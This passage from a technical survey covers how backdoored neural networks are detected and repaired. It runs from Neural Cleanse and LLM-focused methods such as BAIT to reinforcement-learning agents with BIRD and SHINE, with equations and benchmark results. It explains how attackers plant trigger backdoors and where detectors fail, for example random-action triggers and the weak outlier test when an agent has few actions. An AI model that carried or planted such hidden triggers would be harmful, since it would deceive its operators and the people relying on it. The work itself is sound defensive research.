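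The main cause is the composition of the training data, though network design and training procedure also contribute. If one person in a set of face photographs always wears the same unusual glasses, the network may learn to identify that person by the glasses, which is the same kind of shortcut an attacker creates deliberately. It would then label anyone else wearing them as that person.

Better search methods expose more of these shortcuts. The method by Tao and colleagues that drops the mask gives each pixel two adjustable numbers, $b_p$ for brightening and $b_n$ for darkening:

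$$x' = \operatorname{clip}\Big(x + \tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh b_p + 1\big) - \tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh b_n + 1\big)\Big)$$

"Clip" keeps the result within the valid brightness range. The tanh curve is flat at both ends, so each number tends to settle at no change or full change rather than at the faint in-between values that Neural Cleanse produces. In a normally trained ImageNet network, Neural Cleanse needed to alter about 27,000 pixels to make the network classify sea turtles as kangaroos, and it succeeded on 28% of new turtle pictures. The newer method needed to alter 822 pixels and succeeded on 70%.

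Even with a better search, the operator can't tell who is responsible for a small trigger. If triggers shrink for both clean and infected classes, detection improves only where the difference in trigger size between them grows.

Reese and colleagues report a more reassuring result for the traffic-sign networks in a TrojAI round. Their testers optimised small patches on the signs, similar in form to the planted triggers, for both clean and infected networks. In infected networks, this sometimes recovered the attacker's trigger. No other patch worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers were built to work nearly always. The networks had been hardened to varying degrees against adversarial examples, and the patches had to sit on the sign, which may explain why the natural triggers were weaker than those in the downloaded models. An operator who knows what form a realistic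 trigger would take can restrict the search similarly to rule out some false alarms.

Some clean networks are consistently hard to judge, although natural triggers don't explain every false alarm. In nine of the first twelve TrojAI rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean networks misled at least half of the teams.

Natural triggers are still worth removing, because anyone with a copy of the network can find one and use it. In tests by Tao, Wang and colleagues, retraining against these triggers worked and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

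### Language models, and where the approach stands

Text creates a new difficulty for the search. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but there is nothing between one word and the next for gradient descent to move through. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, get around this by letting each position in the trigger hold a blend of every token in the vocabulary (a token is a word or part of a word). Token $i$ gets the weight

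$$w_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the $z_i$ are adjustable numbers and $T$ is called the temperature. At a high temperature the blend is even and the search moves easily. Lowering the temperature step by step concentrates the weight on one token, until the blend becomes actual text. Reese and colleagues report that unlearning with the resulting triggers reduced attack success from 98.7% to 5.8%.

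*CSO-LLM* (2026) includes a search without gradients. Like Neural Cleanse, it still goes through a list of possible target classes. For each class, it scores every token by how well it works alone as a trigger and keeps the best few. It then repeatedly extends these by one token, trying every order and keeping the best, until a longer trigger brings too little improvement.

A chatbot has no fixed list of possible targets, because the attacker's target can be any text. BAIT, which Reese and colleagues describe, therefore searches for the target instead of the trigger. Training a backdoor into a language model makes it more likely to follow each word of the target with the next. If the defender supplies the first word after ordinary prompts, the model tends to produce the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word and flags the model if one of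 them leads to an unusually probable continuation. On 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT achieved an average AUC of 0.98. Five methods adapted to search for the trigger and target together averaged 0.61.

These backdoors all produced a fixed text, usually 5 to 20 words long. If a backdoor instead made a model write subtly faulty code that differed each time, there would be no fixed text to find.

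Reviewing the whole programme, Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in its competitive rounds, especially as the networks grew larger. It achieved acceptable results in more than half of the rounds, but teams had to do substantial work to adapt it to each new kind of model. They list much the same weaknesses that Neural Cleanse had in 2019, including heavy computation and difficulty with several triggers for one class or with triggers that vary or are not small. They consider large language models an unsolved problem, despite BAIT's perfect scores in the contest, because a trigger there can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, and no search can cover all possible inputs.

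## Running Neural Cleanse on an agent with a visual trigger

An agent that picks from a short list of actions has a policy network much like a classifier, so the search in step one works on it with few changes. The outlier test in step two also works, but an agent with four actions gives it only four numbers to compare. Step three is the hardest to adapt, because unlearning requires a correct answer for each stamped image, and the frames of a game aren't labeled with correct moves.

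### From classes to actions

| On a classifier | On an agent | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | Possible actions | Directly, if the list is finite |
| Clean images | States recorded while the policy plays in the clean environment | Well, though neighbouring frames are nearly identical |
| Correct labels | None | Steps one and two don't need them, but unlearning does |
| A small change that forces every image into one class | A small change that forces one action in every state | Directly |
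| Comparing mask sizes across classes | Comparing mask sizes across actions | Poorly, if there are few actions |
| Accuracy on clean images | Return in the clean environment | Well, but the agent has to play whole episodes |
| Attack success rate | Share of triggered states with the target action, or the loss of return | These two measures can disagree |

In *BIRD*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) adapted Neural Cleanse to reinforcement-learning agents as a baseline for their own detection method. They ran each policy, recorded the states it met and the actions it chose, and treated each possible action in turn as the target class. If one action had an unusually small trigger, they counted the policy as backdoored.

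They measured size by the number of altered pixels (the L0 norm), whereas Wang and colleagues summed the mask values (the L1 norm). This can change the result because the original search tends to produce faint, widespread masks, whose L0 norm is much larger than their L1 norm.

The recorded states replace the clean images, but states recorded close together vary little. A batch of 32 consecutive Breakout frames gives the search little more information than a single frame, so an operator should draw states from many points in many episodes.

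Atari agents usually receive the last few frames together so that they can tell which way the ball is moving. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti and colleagues stamp the patch on the newest frame only. Neural Cleanse's original mask treats all colour channels alike, so if the operator passes the frames in as channels, the reconstructed trigger will overwrite the same spot in every frame. Giving the mask a separate value for each frame avoids this but makes the search larger.

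The search also tests a trigger only on states from clean play. If a patch stays on the screen for several seconds, the agent's wrong moves will take it into positions it would never reach in clean play, so the search misses them. This matters little if the trigger forces the same action everywhere, but more if its effect depends on the situation.

### What an agent lacks

Detection doesn't need ground-truth labels, which an agent's states lack. For each action, the search only checks whether the stamped states produce that action. The missing labels are a problem for repair, because unlearning needs held-out samples with ground-truth labels, as *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) notes.

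Kiourti and colleagues encountered this problem when they considered another classifier defence that ends in retraining. Such retraining needs a correct action as the label for each state, but the backdoored policy supplies only a distribution over actions. Retraining the agent by reinforcement learning avoids the need for labels, but if the attacker supplied the environment, using it again may introduce more poisoned states.

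One option is to use the agent's own choices as labels. The operator records the agent's action in a clean state, stamps the reconstructed trigger on that state, and trains the agent to take the same action. This is reasonable because the attacker wanted the agent to play well without the trigger, so its choices in clean states should mostly be good. But the retrained agent will also copy any mistakes, and it learns nothing about states that weren't recorded.

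A robot arm also has no list of target classes. Each joint takes a command from a continuous range, and the attacker may have chosen any combination. An operator could test a grid of candidate commands, but five levels for each of six joints would already require $5^6 = 15{,}625$ searches. Kiourti and colleagues wrote in 2019 that agents with continuous outputs would need entirely new defences, since all the known ones assumed discrete outputs. Chen, Guo and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse only on agents with discrete actions.

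A classifier fails as soon as it labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, but an agent can also recover from a wrong output. In Breakout, a wrong move matters only if the paddle then misses the ball, and the agent often has time to correct it because about 20 states pass between bounces off the paddle. A reconstructed trigger that forces "left" in 99% of states therefore controls the agent's actions, but that percentage doesn't show how much return the agent would lose.

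Mask sizes could also be harder to compare in an agent because an action like "left", unlike a stop sign, has no typical appearance. Making a clean classifier label every image a stop sign takes a fairly large change. But "left" is the right move whenever the ball is about to land to the left of the paddle, and the ball is only a few pixels across. A false ball painted on the screen, no larger than an attacker's trigger, might well change a clean agent's move.

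Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but Kiourti and colleagues saw a related effect inside a backdoored Breakout agent. They grouped states by the network's internal activity, hoping that triggered states would form their own cluster. Instead, the triggered states fell inside one of the clean clusters, and the agent appeared to choose the target action for two different reasons even in clean states.

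### The outlier test with four actions

Suppose an agent has four actions and the search returns masks of size 9, 40, 52 and 61. The median is 46, halfway between 40 and 52. The distances from the median are 37, 6, 6 and 15, so the median absolute deviation is 10.5, halfway between 6 and 15. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 15.6. The anomaly index of the smallest mask is therefore 37/15.6, or about 2.4, so the test flags the agent.

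Now suppose the masks have sizes 9, 25, 52 and 70. The smallest mask is the same as before. The median is 38.5, the distances from it are 29.5, 13.5, 13.5 and 31.5, and the median absolute deviation is 21.5. The index is 29.5/31.9, or about 0.9, so the test passes the agent as clean.

With so few actions, the verdict depends mostly on how much the other three masks happen to differ. The formula for the index simplifies in this case. If the sizes in ascending order are $s_1, s_2, s_3, s_4$, the test flags the smallest exactly when

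$$\frac{s_2+s_3}{2} - s_1 \;>\; 1.4826\,(s_4 - s_2)$$

The left side is the distance from the smallest mask to the median, and the right side is about one and a half times the spread of the other three masks. In the first example, 37 is greater than 31.1. In the second, 29.5 is far less than 66.7, and even a mask of size zero would not have been flagged, since its distance from the median would be only 38.5.

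With three actions, Neural Cleanse flags the smallest mask only if the gap in size between it and the middle mask is at least about three times the gap between the middle and largest masks. Qiu and colleagues proved that with two actions, the anomaly index is always 0.67.

The test can also wrongly flag clean agents that have few actions. If a clean agent's mask sizes were independent draws from a normal distribution, the test would flag about 21% of clean agents with four actions and about 23% of those with three. Real mask sizes won't follow that distribution exactly, so these figures are only rough, but they suggest that an index slightly above 2 is weak evidence that a Breakout agent has a backdoor.

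Changing the threshold doesn't help much, because any threshold compares one number with only three others. An operator can instead look at the sizes directly, or compare the agent with clean agents trained for the same game. Training clean agents is feasible for Atari, where a training run took Kiourti and colleagues about 2.4 hours on a machine with four graphics cards, but it's much less practical when the agent took weeks to train.

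### Whether the search finds the trigger

Kiourti and colleagues ran the earliest test, which is also the most favourable. They considered Neural Cleanse the most promising of the classifier defences because it doesn't need the training data, and they tried it on two backdoored Breakout agents. Both agents responded to the small patch in the corner of the screen.

In the first agent, the patch forced one particular action. The search found a trigger close to the real one, and the researchers judged that a defender looking at the picture would arguably claim to have detected it. This shows that the search can recover a patch from an agent. But they don't report an anomaly index, so it's unclear whether the outlier test would have flagged the trigger with four actions to compare.

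In the second agent, the patch caused random actions. The attacker had trained this backdoor by replacing the agent's choice with a random action whenever the patch appeared, and rewarding every such action. The search returned four different triggers, one for each action, and none matched the patch.

This failure occurs because the attacker's patch scores poorly on the objective in step one, whichever action is the target. Suppose the patch makes all four actions equally likely. Any target action then has a probability of 0.25 and a cross-entropy of $-\ln 0.25$, about 1.39. A change that gives the target action a probability of 0.99 has a cross-entropy of about 0.01. The search also shrinks the mask only while the success rate stays above 99%, and the patch reaches about 25%.

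Kiourti and colleagues expected Neural Cleanse to miss the backdoor that triggers random actions, since the method covers only backdoors with a single target class. This gap is serious for an agent, because a self-driving car that steers at random is as dangerous as one that always steers left. In Breakout, the agent lost a life after an average of 20 consecutive triggered states when the patch caused random actions, compared with 24 when it forced one action.

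A trigger in a physical scene is harder still to describe with a mask and pattern. *BEAT* (2025) plants backdoors in embodied agents (agents that act in a physical or simulated space) that run on models that process both images and text. The trigger is an object in the scene. Its appearance varies widely, so the attackers train the agent on many views of it and on matching scenes with and without it. The backdoored agents carried out the attacker's multi-step plan up to 80% of the time and almost never started it when the object was absent.

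An object moves across the picture as the agent walks around it, but step one assumes a single mask that overwrites the same pixels in every image. Step one also assumes that the attacker's goal is one of a list of classes, whereas a plan can be any sequence of steps. Both conflicts arise whatever the size of the object.

*TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests an adapted version of Neural Cleanse against an object trigger, a magenta sphere in the simulated scene that the agent sees through its ordinary camera. The attack targets world-model agents, which learn to predict how their environment will develop and use those predictions to choose actions. The attacker tampers only with the part that makes the predictions.

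The defence test used DreamerV3, a well-known agent of this kind, on a task where a simulated finger spins an object. The sphere appeared halfway through each episode and stayed visible for 16% of it. The attacker wanted the agent to set every part of its action to 0.5, so Huang and colleagues searched for triggers that force continuous actions. They then used the result to filter incoming images instead of retraining the agent.

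| DreamerV3 on the finger task | Clean return | Loss of return with the sphere | Distance from the attacker's action, sphere visible | Distance after the sphere has gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 654.40 | 50.28% | 0.0178 | 0.0076 |
| Adapted Neural Cleanse | 652.90 | 50.38% | 0.0187 | 0.0068 |

A distance of zero means the agent does exactly what the attacker wants. An agent without a backdoor has a distance of about 0.92.

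The adapted Neural Cleanse barely changed any of the four figures. The filter was evidently letting the sphere through, because the agent took the attacker's action while the sphere was in view. The almost unchanged clean return fits this explanation, since a filter that rarely intervenes does little harm. The agent also keeps taking the attacker's action after the sphere has disappeared, because its memory of earlier observations carries the effect forward. This is unusual for a backdoor, but it can't be the reason for the failure, which also occurred with the sphere in view.

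The search is therefore the most likely weak point, although a good reconstruction with a badly set filter would produce the same result. Fine-pruning, which doesn't reconstruct a trigger, did somewhat better. With 15% of the features pruned, the loss of return fell to about 28%, and the distance after the sphere disappeared rose to 0.53. But the agent still behaved as the attacker intended while the sphere was visible, and its clean return dropped by about 6%. All of these figures come from one task, with ten episodes per condition.

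### Whether a small trigger gives the agent away

*BIRD* contains the broadest detection test. Chen, Guo and colleagues trained ten policies for each of nine attack scenarios, five with a backdoor and five without. Neural Cleanse could run in six of the scenarios but not in the other three, where the trigger was an opponent's behaviour. Four of the six were Atari games (Breakout, Space Invaders, Qbert and Seaquest) with the attack from *TrojDRL*. The other two came from the battle game StarCraft, where a team of agents cooperates and the attacker adds a small patch to their observations.

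The researchers also ran Pixel, a later search method by Tao and colleagues that adjusts pixels directly without a mask. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of flagged policies that have a backdoor with the share of backdoored policies that the method flags. A perfect detector scores 1. With five backdoored and five clean policies, flagging all ten gives an F1 of 0.667, so a method with a lower score does worse than one that flags every policy.

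Both methods performed poorly in all six scenarios. Chen, Guo and colleagues conclude that classifier methods generalise badly because they ignore the sequence of decisions an agent makes. That may be true, but the main comparison in the four Atari scenarios also used a version of the attack that Kiourti and colleagues had already found Neural Cleanse couldn't detect. This version has no fixed target action, and the researchers chose it because it is harder to detect. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether Neural Cleanse can detect backdoors that force one action.

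A separate experiment in *BIRD* tests more directly how well trigger size identifies backdoored policies. It used triggers reconstructed by BIRD's own method, so the results don't depend on Neural Cleanse's search. A policy was flagged based only on whether the number of altered pixels fell below a threshold. The F1 score was 0.571 in Qbert, 0.347 in one of the StarCraft scenarios, and 0.263 in a two-player contest where the trigger was an opponent's behaviour.

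All three scores are below 0.667, even though the researchers tuned the threshold carefully and reported the best result. They can't have tried every threshold, because a very high one would have flagged all ten policies and scored 0.667. The scores of 0.347 and 0.263 also can't come from a single count over ten policies, so they are presumably averages of some kind. Still, size clearly didn't separate infected policies from clean ones well. Chen, Guo and colleagues attribute this to noisy perturbations and adversarial examples, which can be as small as a planted trigger.

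This experiment used one trigger per policy and compared sizes across policies, so it tested whether a small trigger indicates a backdoor without relying on an outlier test, which is weak with only four numbers. An agent with hundreds of actions would give the outlier test more numbers to compare, but clean agents can still have small triggers.

*TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest failure. Neural Cleanse detected no triggers in backdoored agents on any of four control tasks, with results averaged over five random seeds. The tasks were Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum), Pendulum (balancing a single one), and BipedalWalker and Hopper (controlling simulated walking and hopping robots).

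These agents receive a short list of measurements, such as joint angles and speeds, rather than images, so the test is only indirect evidence about visual triggers. It's also difficult to tell which step failed. Three of the tasks have continuous actions, and Li and colleagues don't say what they used in place of classes. They also don't report mask sizes or how the method did on clean agents.

Acrobot does have discrete actions, but only three, so the outlier test would have flagged the smallest mask only if the other two were close in size. An observation in Acrobot also consists of six numbers, so no mask can be larger than 6. On a screen of 84 by 84 pixels, a patch of nine pixels stands out from a mask of several hundred, but mask sizes in Acrobot can't differ that much. The test could therefore have missed the right trigger even if the search had found it.

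Li and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. Their triggers are minimal and may be hard to tell from ordinary variation in the measurements. The agent's response to the trigger may also depend on the situation, rather than being the same action everywhere.

Neither explanation is fully convincing without more data. Neural Cleanse searches for unusually small triggers, so a minimal trigger should be easier to detect, provided that clean agents need larger changes. The planted triggers also produced the attacker's action roughly 90% of the time or more, so their effect can depend only to a limited extent on the situation. However, the search normally requires a success rate above 99%, so it would reject a trigger that works 90% of the time and return something larger.

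### What retraining does to the agent

In *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), Chen and colleagues used Neural Cleanse as a baseline for repairing backdoored agents in Pong and Breakout. The trigger was again a 3-by-3 square, which appeared at a rate of 25% in Pong and 20% in Breakout. They stopped each game of Pong after the first point, so a score of 1 means the agent always won that point and −1 means it always lost it. They ended Breakout games after 550 steps.

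| Average score | Pong, no trigger | Pong, with trigger | Breakout, no trigger | Breakout, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored agent, untreated | 1.000 | 0.033 | 22.93 | 16.25 |
| After Neural Cleanse | 0.867 | −0.037 | 8.22 | 6.45 |

The repair did not remove the backdoor in Pong. The repaired agent won about 93% of the points without the trigger and about 48% with it, compared with 52% for the untreated agent with the trigger. The difference between 48% and 52% is well within the spread of the results, so the repair had no measurable effect on the trigger, and it made ordinary play slightly worse.

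In Breakout, the repair cut the agent's score without the trigger from 22.93 to 8.22, a loss of 64%. The repaired agent scored lower without the trigger than the unrepaired agent did under attack.

It's less clear whether the Breakout backdoor survived the repair. The trigger lowered the untreated agent's score by 29% relative to its clean score, and the repaired agent's by 22%. The repair may have weakened the backdoor a little, or the repaired agent may already have been playing so badly that its score had less room to fall.

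*Plan2Cleanse* doesn't state how the researchers adapted Neural Cleanse to agents, where the labels came from, whether the reconstructed triggers resembled the square, or how long the retraining lasted. But they kept the number of game steps similar across methods, and the repair from *BIRD* used about 30,000 steps in Pong and 50,000 in Breakout. For comparison, the agents in *TrojDRL* trained on 80 million states.

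The damage may have come from poor labels or from recorded states that covered too little of the game. The reconstructed trigger may also have overlapped part of the screen where the ball travels, in which case unlearning would have taught the agent to ignore the ball there.

Retraining the agent on clean states alone would show whether the stamped trigger or the extra training caused the harm. Wang and colleagues ran a similar control for their classifiers. Without such a control for the agent, the result is good evidence against this particular adaptation, but not against every way of retraining an agent on a reconstructed trigger.

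Small errors also do more harm to an agent than to a classifier. Suppose retraining makes the agent choose a wrong move in 1% of states. A comparable flaw would lower a classifier's accuracy by one percentage point. In Breakout, with 20 states between bounces, the agent would make at least one wrong move during about 18% of the ball's trips. It would recover from many of them, but a missed ball loses a life and all the points that would have followed. An operator who checks only how often the repaired agent agrees with the old one could easily overlook this loss, so the check has to include whole games.

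For each of two rival defences, the table in *Plan2Cleanse* reports the same score and spread with the trigger as without it, down to the last digit. That would be unlikely if the researchers had played separate games for each condition, so the table deserves some caution. The scores for Neural Cleanse do differ between the conditions, so this possible problem doesn't obviously affect them.

To repair a reinforcement-learning agent, the operator can add the reconstructed trigger to its observations and continue training it on the real reward. This needs no labels because the reward already penalises the attacker's action. Chen, Guo and colleagues tried this with the triggers from their search. The agents learned to play well when the reconstructed trigger was present, but the original trigger still worked. Adding random noise to the reconstructed trigger during training didn't solve the problem.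 The original lost its effect only if the reconstruction was very similar to it, and play in the clean environment often got worse.

The StarCraft results show that this repair can achieve little. One of the backdoored teams won 93.0% of its games without the trigger and 1.3% with it. After retraining with the reconstructed trigger, it won 6.7% of its games when the original trigger was present. The researchers also added a constraint that kept the team's behaviour in clean states close to what it had been.

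By contrast, unlearning worked on the Trojan Square network, a classifier, even though the reconstructed trigger looked nothing like the attacker's. Chen, Guo and colleagues found that the reconstructed and original triggers activate many of the same neurons in an agent, but ordinary retraining didn't make enough use of that overlap. *BIRD* therefore resets some of those neurons before retraining.

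Further training in the clean environment did no better. In Breakout, it raised the backdoored agents' average score under attack from 8.0 to 10.6, compared with around 300 in clean games. Wang and colleagues similarly found that retraining the BadNets classifiers on clean images alone did little to weaken their backdoors.

Chen, Guo and colleagues also ran their full repair, including the reset, with the triggers from Neural Cleanse and Pixel. Both did worse than the triggers from their own search. Since the repair was the same each time, the difference must come from the triggers. Better retraining alone would therefore not fix Neural Cleanse on these agents, because its search would still produce the wrong patch for the agent to unlearn.

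## Finding visual triggers by their effect on reward

Neural Cleanse searches for a patch that forces one action, so it returns the wrong patch when the attacker's trigger causes random moves. A defender has another clue when the model is an agent, because an attacker who plants a backdoor usually tampers with the rewards during training. The agent then learns to expect a high return in states with the trigger, although the real game gives no extra reward for the attacker's action.

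Chen, Guo and colleagues built BIRD around this false expectation. BIRD searches for the change to the screen that the agent's value function gives the highest value, then runs the agent in the game with that change in place and measures the true return. If the agent is backdoored, its value function predicts a very high return but the true return is very low. A clean agent learned its value function from the true reward, so a change with a high predicted value should either improve the agent's true return or make little difference to it.

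BIRD first searches for patches that the agent overrates, then checks whether they cause harm. A search for harmful patches alone would flag every agent, because painting over the ball can make even a clean agent lose.

### How BIRD searches

Let $\Delta$ be an array the size of the screen that holds the amount to add to each pixel. At its core, the search solves

$$\max_{\Delta}\; \sum_s \rho^{\pi}(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s+\Delta)\; Q^{\pi}(s+\Delta,\, a)$$

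Here $\rho^{\pi}(s)$ is how often the agent visits state $s$, $\pi(a \mid s+\Delta)$ is the probability that it chooses action $a$ when it sees the altered state, and $Q^{\pi}$ is its learned estimate of the return.

The formula contains no target action, so one search covers the whole agent, whether it has four actions or a continuous range of them. The search can also find a trigger that causes random moves, because the attacker rewarded all of those moves during training.

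Many meaningless changes might also raise the value estimate a little. BIRD discourages them with two penalties:

$$R_1(\Delta) = \sum_{i,j} |\Delta_{i,j}| \qquad\qquad R_2(\Delta) = \sum_{i,j} (\Delta_{i+1,j}-\Delta_{i,j})^2 + \sum_{i,j} (\Delta_{i,j+1}-\Delta_{i,j})^2$$

$R_1$ keeps the change small. $R_2$ adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours solid patches over scattered specks. For example, nine pixels changed by 1 give $R_1 = 9$ wherever they are. Away from the screen's edges, they give $R_2 = 12$ as a 3-by-3 block but 36 as nine separate dots. Chen, Guo and colleagues justify this preference by noting that existing attacks use dense patches, which are easier to place in the physical world.

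BIRD doesn't adjust $\Delta$ directly. For each pixel it draws a number $p_{i,j}$ from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over the range from 0 to 1, and converts it to a change between −1 and 1:

$$p_{i,j} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\; \alpha + e_{i,j}), \qquad \Delta_{i,j} = 2p_{i,j} - 1$$

The user fixes $\alpha$, and the search adjusts $e_{i,j}$. If $e_{i,j}$ is zero, the average change to that pixel is zero. Positive values darken the pixel and negative values brighten it. With $\alpha = 2$ and $e_{i,j} = 6$, the average of $p_{i,j}$ is $2/10$, so the average change is −0.6. A neural network with weights $\theta$ computes $e$ from the current state, which in principle lets the reconstructed trigger move from frame to frame. The full objective is then

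$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s+\Delta)\,Q^{\pi}(s+\Delta,a) \;-\; \lambda_1 R_1(\Delta) \;-\; \lambda_2 R_2(\Delta)\Big]$$

(The published formula has plus signs in front of the penalties, which works only if $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are negative.)

BIRD solves this problem with REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. It samples many changes, scores each one, and shifts the distributions towards the changes that scored well. The final trigger is the average of the distributions, which is less noisy than any single sample.

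REINFORCE needs only the score of each sample, so the search never follows the gradient of the value network. Chen, Guo and colleagues deliberately avoided that gradient because following it could easily produce an adversarial example for the value network, a pattern of specks that inflates the network's estimate without changing what the agent does.

### From a reconstructed trigger to a verdict

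BIRD judges an agent by its change in true return:

$$\phi(\pi, \Delta) = \frac{\bar\eta(\pi, \Delta) - \bar\eta(\pi)}{\eta_{\max}}$$

Here $\bar\eta(\pi)$ is the agent's average return over ordinary games, $\bar\eta(\pi,\Delta)$ is its average return with the reconstructed trigger on every frame, and $\eta_{\max}$ is the largest difference in return possible in the environment. BIRD flags the agent if $\phi$ is −0.9 or lower.

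BIRD's backdoored Breakout agents average 298 points without the original trigger and 8 points with it. Suppose that $\eta_{\max}$ is 300. If the reconstructed trigger also reduces an agent's average from 298 to 8, then $\phi = (8-298)/300 \approx -0.97$, and BIRD flags the agent. If a poorer reconstruction reduces the average only to 60, $\phi$ is −0.79, and BIRD passes the agent as clean even though it lost four fifths of its score. For a clean agent that goes from 298 to 304 points, $\phi$ is +0.02.

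The strict threshold is meant for a defender who has one agent and no clean ones to compare it with. It relies on the agent playing nearly as well as possible, because a mediocre agent has less reward to lose.

The choice of $\eta_{\max}$ matters as much as the threshold. In one StarCraft scenario, the original trigger cut a team's win rate from 74.4% to 6.5%. If the defender divides that loss by 100 percentage points, $\phi$ is −0.68, and even a perfect reconstruction of the trigger wouldn't meet the threshold for a flag. Dividing by the 74.4 points the team could lose gives −0.91.

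The change in return doesn't depend on comparing actions with one another, so it avoids running an outlier test on only four numbers. It also worked better than trigger size, which gave F1 scores below 0.6 on the same reconstructed triggers. The change in return gave F1 scores of 0.909 in Qbert and 1.000 in the StarCraft scenario, but only 0.667 in the two-player contest, no better than flagging every agent.

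The main comparison covered nine scenarios, and BIRD scored far higher than the classifier methods in every one where those methods could run. But each scenario had only ten policies, so one mistake changes the score by about 0.1.

In Space Invaders, the researchers also varied the trigger's shape, size and frequency. Scores ranged from 0.833 for a 5-by-5 square to 1.0 for the default 3-by-3 square, a triangle and a moderately more frequent trigger. With five backdoored and five clean policies, a score of 0.833 is possible only if BIRD found all five backdoors and also flagged two clean policies. Every test used the same five clean policies, and BIRD flagged none of them in the default test. Its result for a clean agent apparently changes between runs of the search, so a defender should run it several times.

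### Resetting neurons before retraining

Ordinary retraining with BIRD's reconstructed trigger does not disable the original trigger, although the two activate many of the same neurons. Chen, Guo and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, which are routes through a few neurons that lead from a trigger to the attacker's action. Retraining can make the reconstructed trigger harmless without breaking the part of its route that the original trigger also uses.

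BIRD breaks that part first:

1. Run the agent with the reconstructed trigger and record how active each neuron is.
2. Take the 10 to 30 most active neurons and set their weights to zero. The defender picks the exact number by watching the first few rounds of retraining.
3. Retrain the whole network under the true reward, adding the reconstructed trigger to some states and leaving others clean.
4. During retraining, limit how far the agent's choices in clean states may drift from its old ones.

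The last step protects ordinary play, which often got worse in the simpler attempts. The researchers wanted to limit the change in the agent's clean return, but computing that return at every training step would be impractical. They limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero if they are identical. With $\pi'$ as the old policy and $\pi_\varphi$ as the retrained one,

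$$|\eta(\pi_\varphi) - \eta(\pi')| \;\le\; C\, \max_{s}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\varphi(s)\,\|\,\pi'(s)\big)$$

where $C$ is a constant. If the two policies choose nearly the same actions in every clean state, their clean returns must also be close.

The table shows game scores for Atari and win rates for StarCraft in the six scenarios with visual triggers. QMIX and COMA are algorithms for training a team. In the triggered games, the original trigger was on every frame.

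| Scenario | No trigger, before repair | No trigger, after | With trigger, before repair | With trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 320 | 8.0 | 269 |
| Space Invaders | 610 | 529 | 19 | 543 |
| Qbert | 13,488 | 13,389 | 150 | 12,694 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 | 1,741 | 146 | 1,686 |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 74.4% | 70.2% | 6.5% | 70.9% |
| StarCraft, COMA | 93.0% | 89.2% | 1.3% | 90.7% |

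The repaired agents played almost as well with the trigger as without it. The largest loss in ordinary play was about 13%, in Space Invaders. BIRD's tests covered ten environments in all, including two more Atari games and three two-player contests. Win rates under attack also mostly recovered in the two-player contests.

The result depended on resetting the neurons. Without the reset, the Qbert agents scored zero with the original trigger on the screen, even though the retraining was otherwise the same.

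Chen, Guo and colleagues also tried to defeat their own repair method, BIRD. They trained backdoored agents with small weights so that no neurons would stand out, but BIRD still raised the Space Invaders score under attack from 170 to 512. They also tried a trigger that changed shape and position, but even before repair that attack lowered the score only from 580 to 510. BIRD's ability to follow a moving trigger is therefore untested.

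Other researchers have confirmed that the repair works against ordinary patch attacks. Yu, Yin and colleagues found that it raised the score under attack from 33 to 404 in Breakout and from 141 to 1,631 in Seaquest. They also tested an attack that limits how much it changes the rewards. Against this attack, BIRD recovered 64% of the lost performance, compared with 88% for ordinary attacks. One would expect a weaker result here, since smaller false rewards should change the value function less.

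BIRD also requires access that some defenders don't have. They must be able to change the agent's weights, run it in an environment that the attacker can't reach, and query its value network. An agent uses the value network in training but often doesn't need it to act, so a supplier may leave it out. Guo and Huang (2026) argue in *PolicyGuard* that defenders typically have neither the weights nor the value network. A careful attacker could also supply a backdoored policy with a clean value network, which Chen, Guo and colleagues acknowledge is a harder case.

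### SHINE: learning from games the agent lost

A clean environment may be the hardest of these requirements to meet. For a self-driving car, it would require a realistic simulator of roads and traffic, and once someone releases such a simulator, an attacker can use it too. In *SHINE*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead start with an agent already running in an environment where triggers may appear, and look for the trigger in the episodes where the agent performed poorly.

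SHINE first fits a model that predicts an episode's total reward from its individual time steps and gives each step a weight for how much it mattered. In the failed episodes, the steps with the largest weights are the most likely to contain the trigger.

It then looks for the part of the screen that caused the agent's action at those steps. Each pixel $j$ gets a mask value $m_j$ that is 1 with probability $\theta_j$ and 0 otherwise, and the search solves

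$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s \odot m)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,R(\theta)$$

where $s \odot m$ is the state with all the unselected pixels blanked out, $a$ is the action the agent really took, and $R$ penalises large masks. (The published formula adds the penalty, which again assumes a negative weight.) The result is the smallest set of pixels that still leads the agent to the same action. Averaging those pixels over the suspicious steps gives the reconstructed trigger. SHINE discards a trigger that is too large, for instance more than 5% of the screen.

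Neural Cleanse adds a pattern to clean images, so it has to work out the trigger's colours. SHINE starts with images that probably already contain the trigger and erases everything else, which lets it copy the colours directly. This may be why SHINE's reconstructions were so accurate. On a fidelity scale where 1 is a perfect match, they scored at least 0.997 in three Atari games and 0.936 in StarCraft.

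Finally, SHINE retrains the agent in the same environment, with a limit on KL divergence like BIRD's. Its guarantee has two parts. Let $\hat\eta$ be the return in the environment with triggers, $\eta$ the return without them, $\pi$ the old policy and $\hat\pi$ the new one. Then

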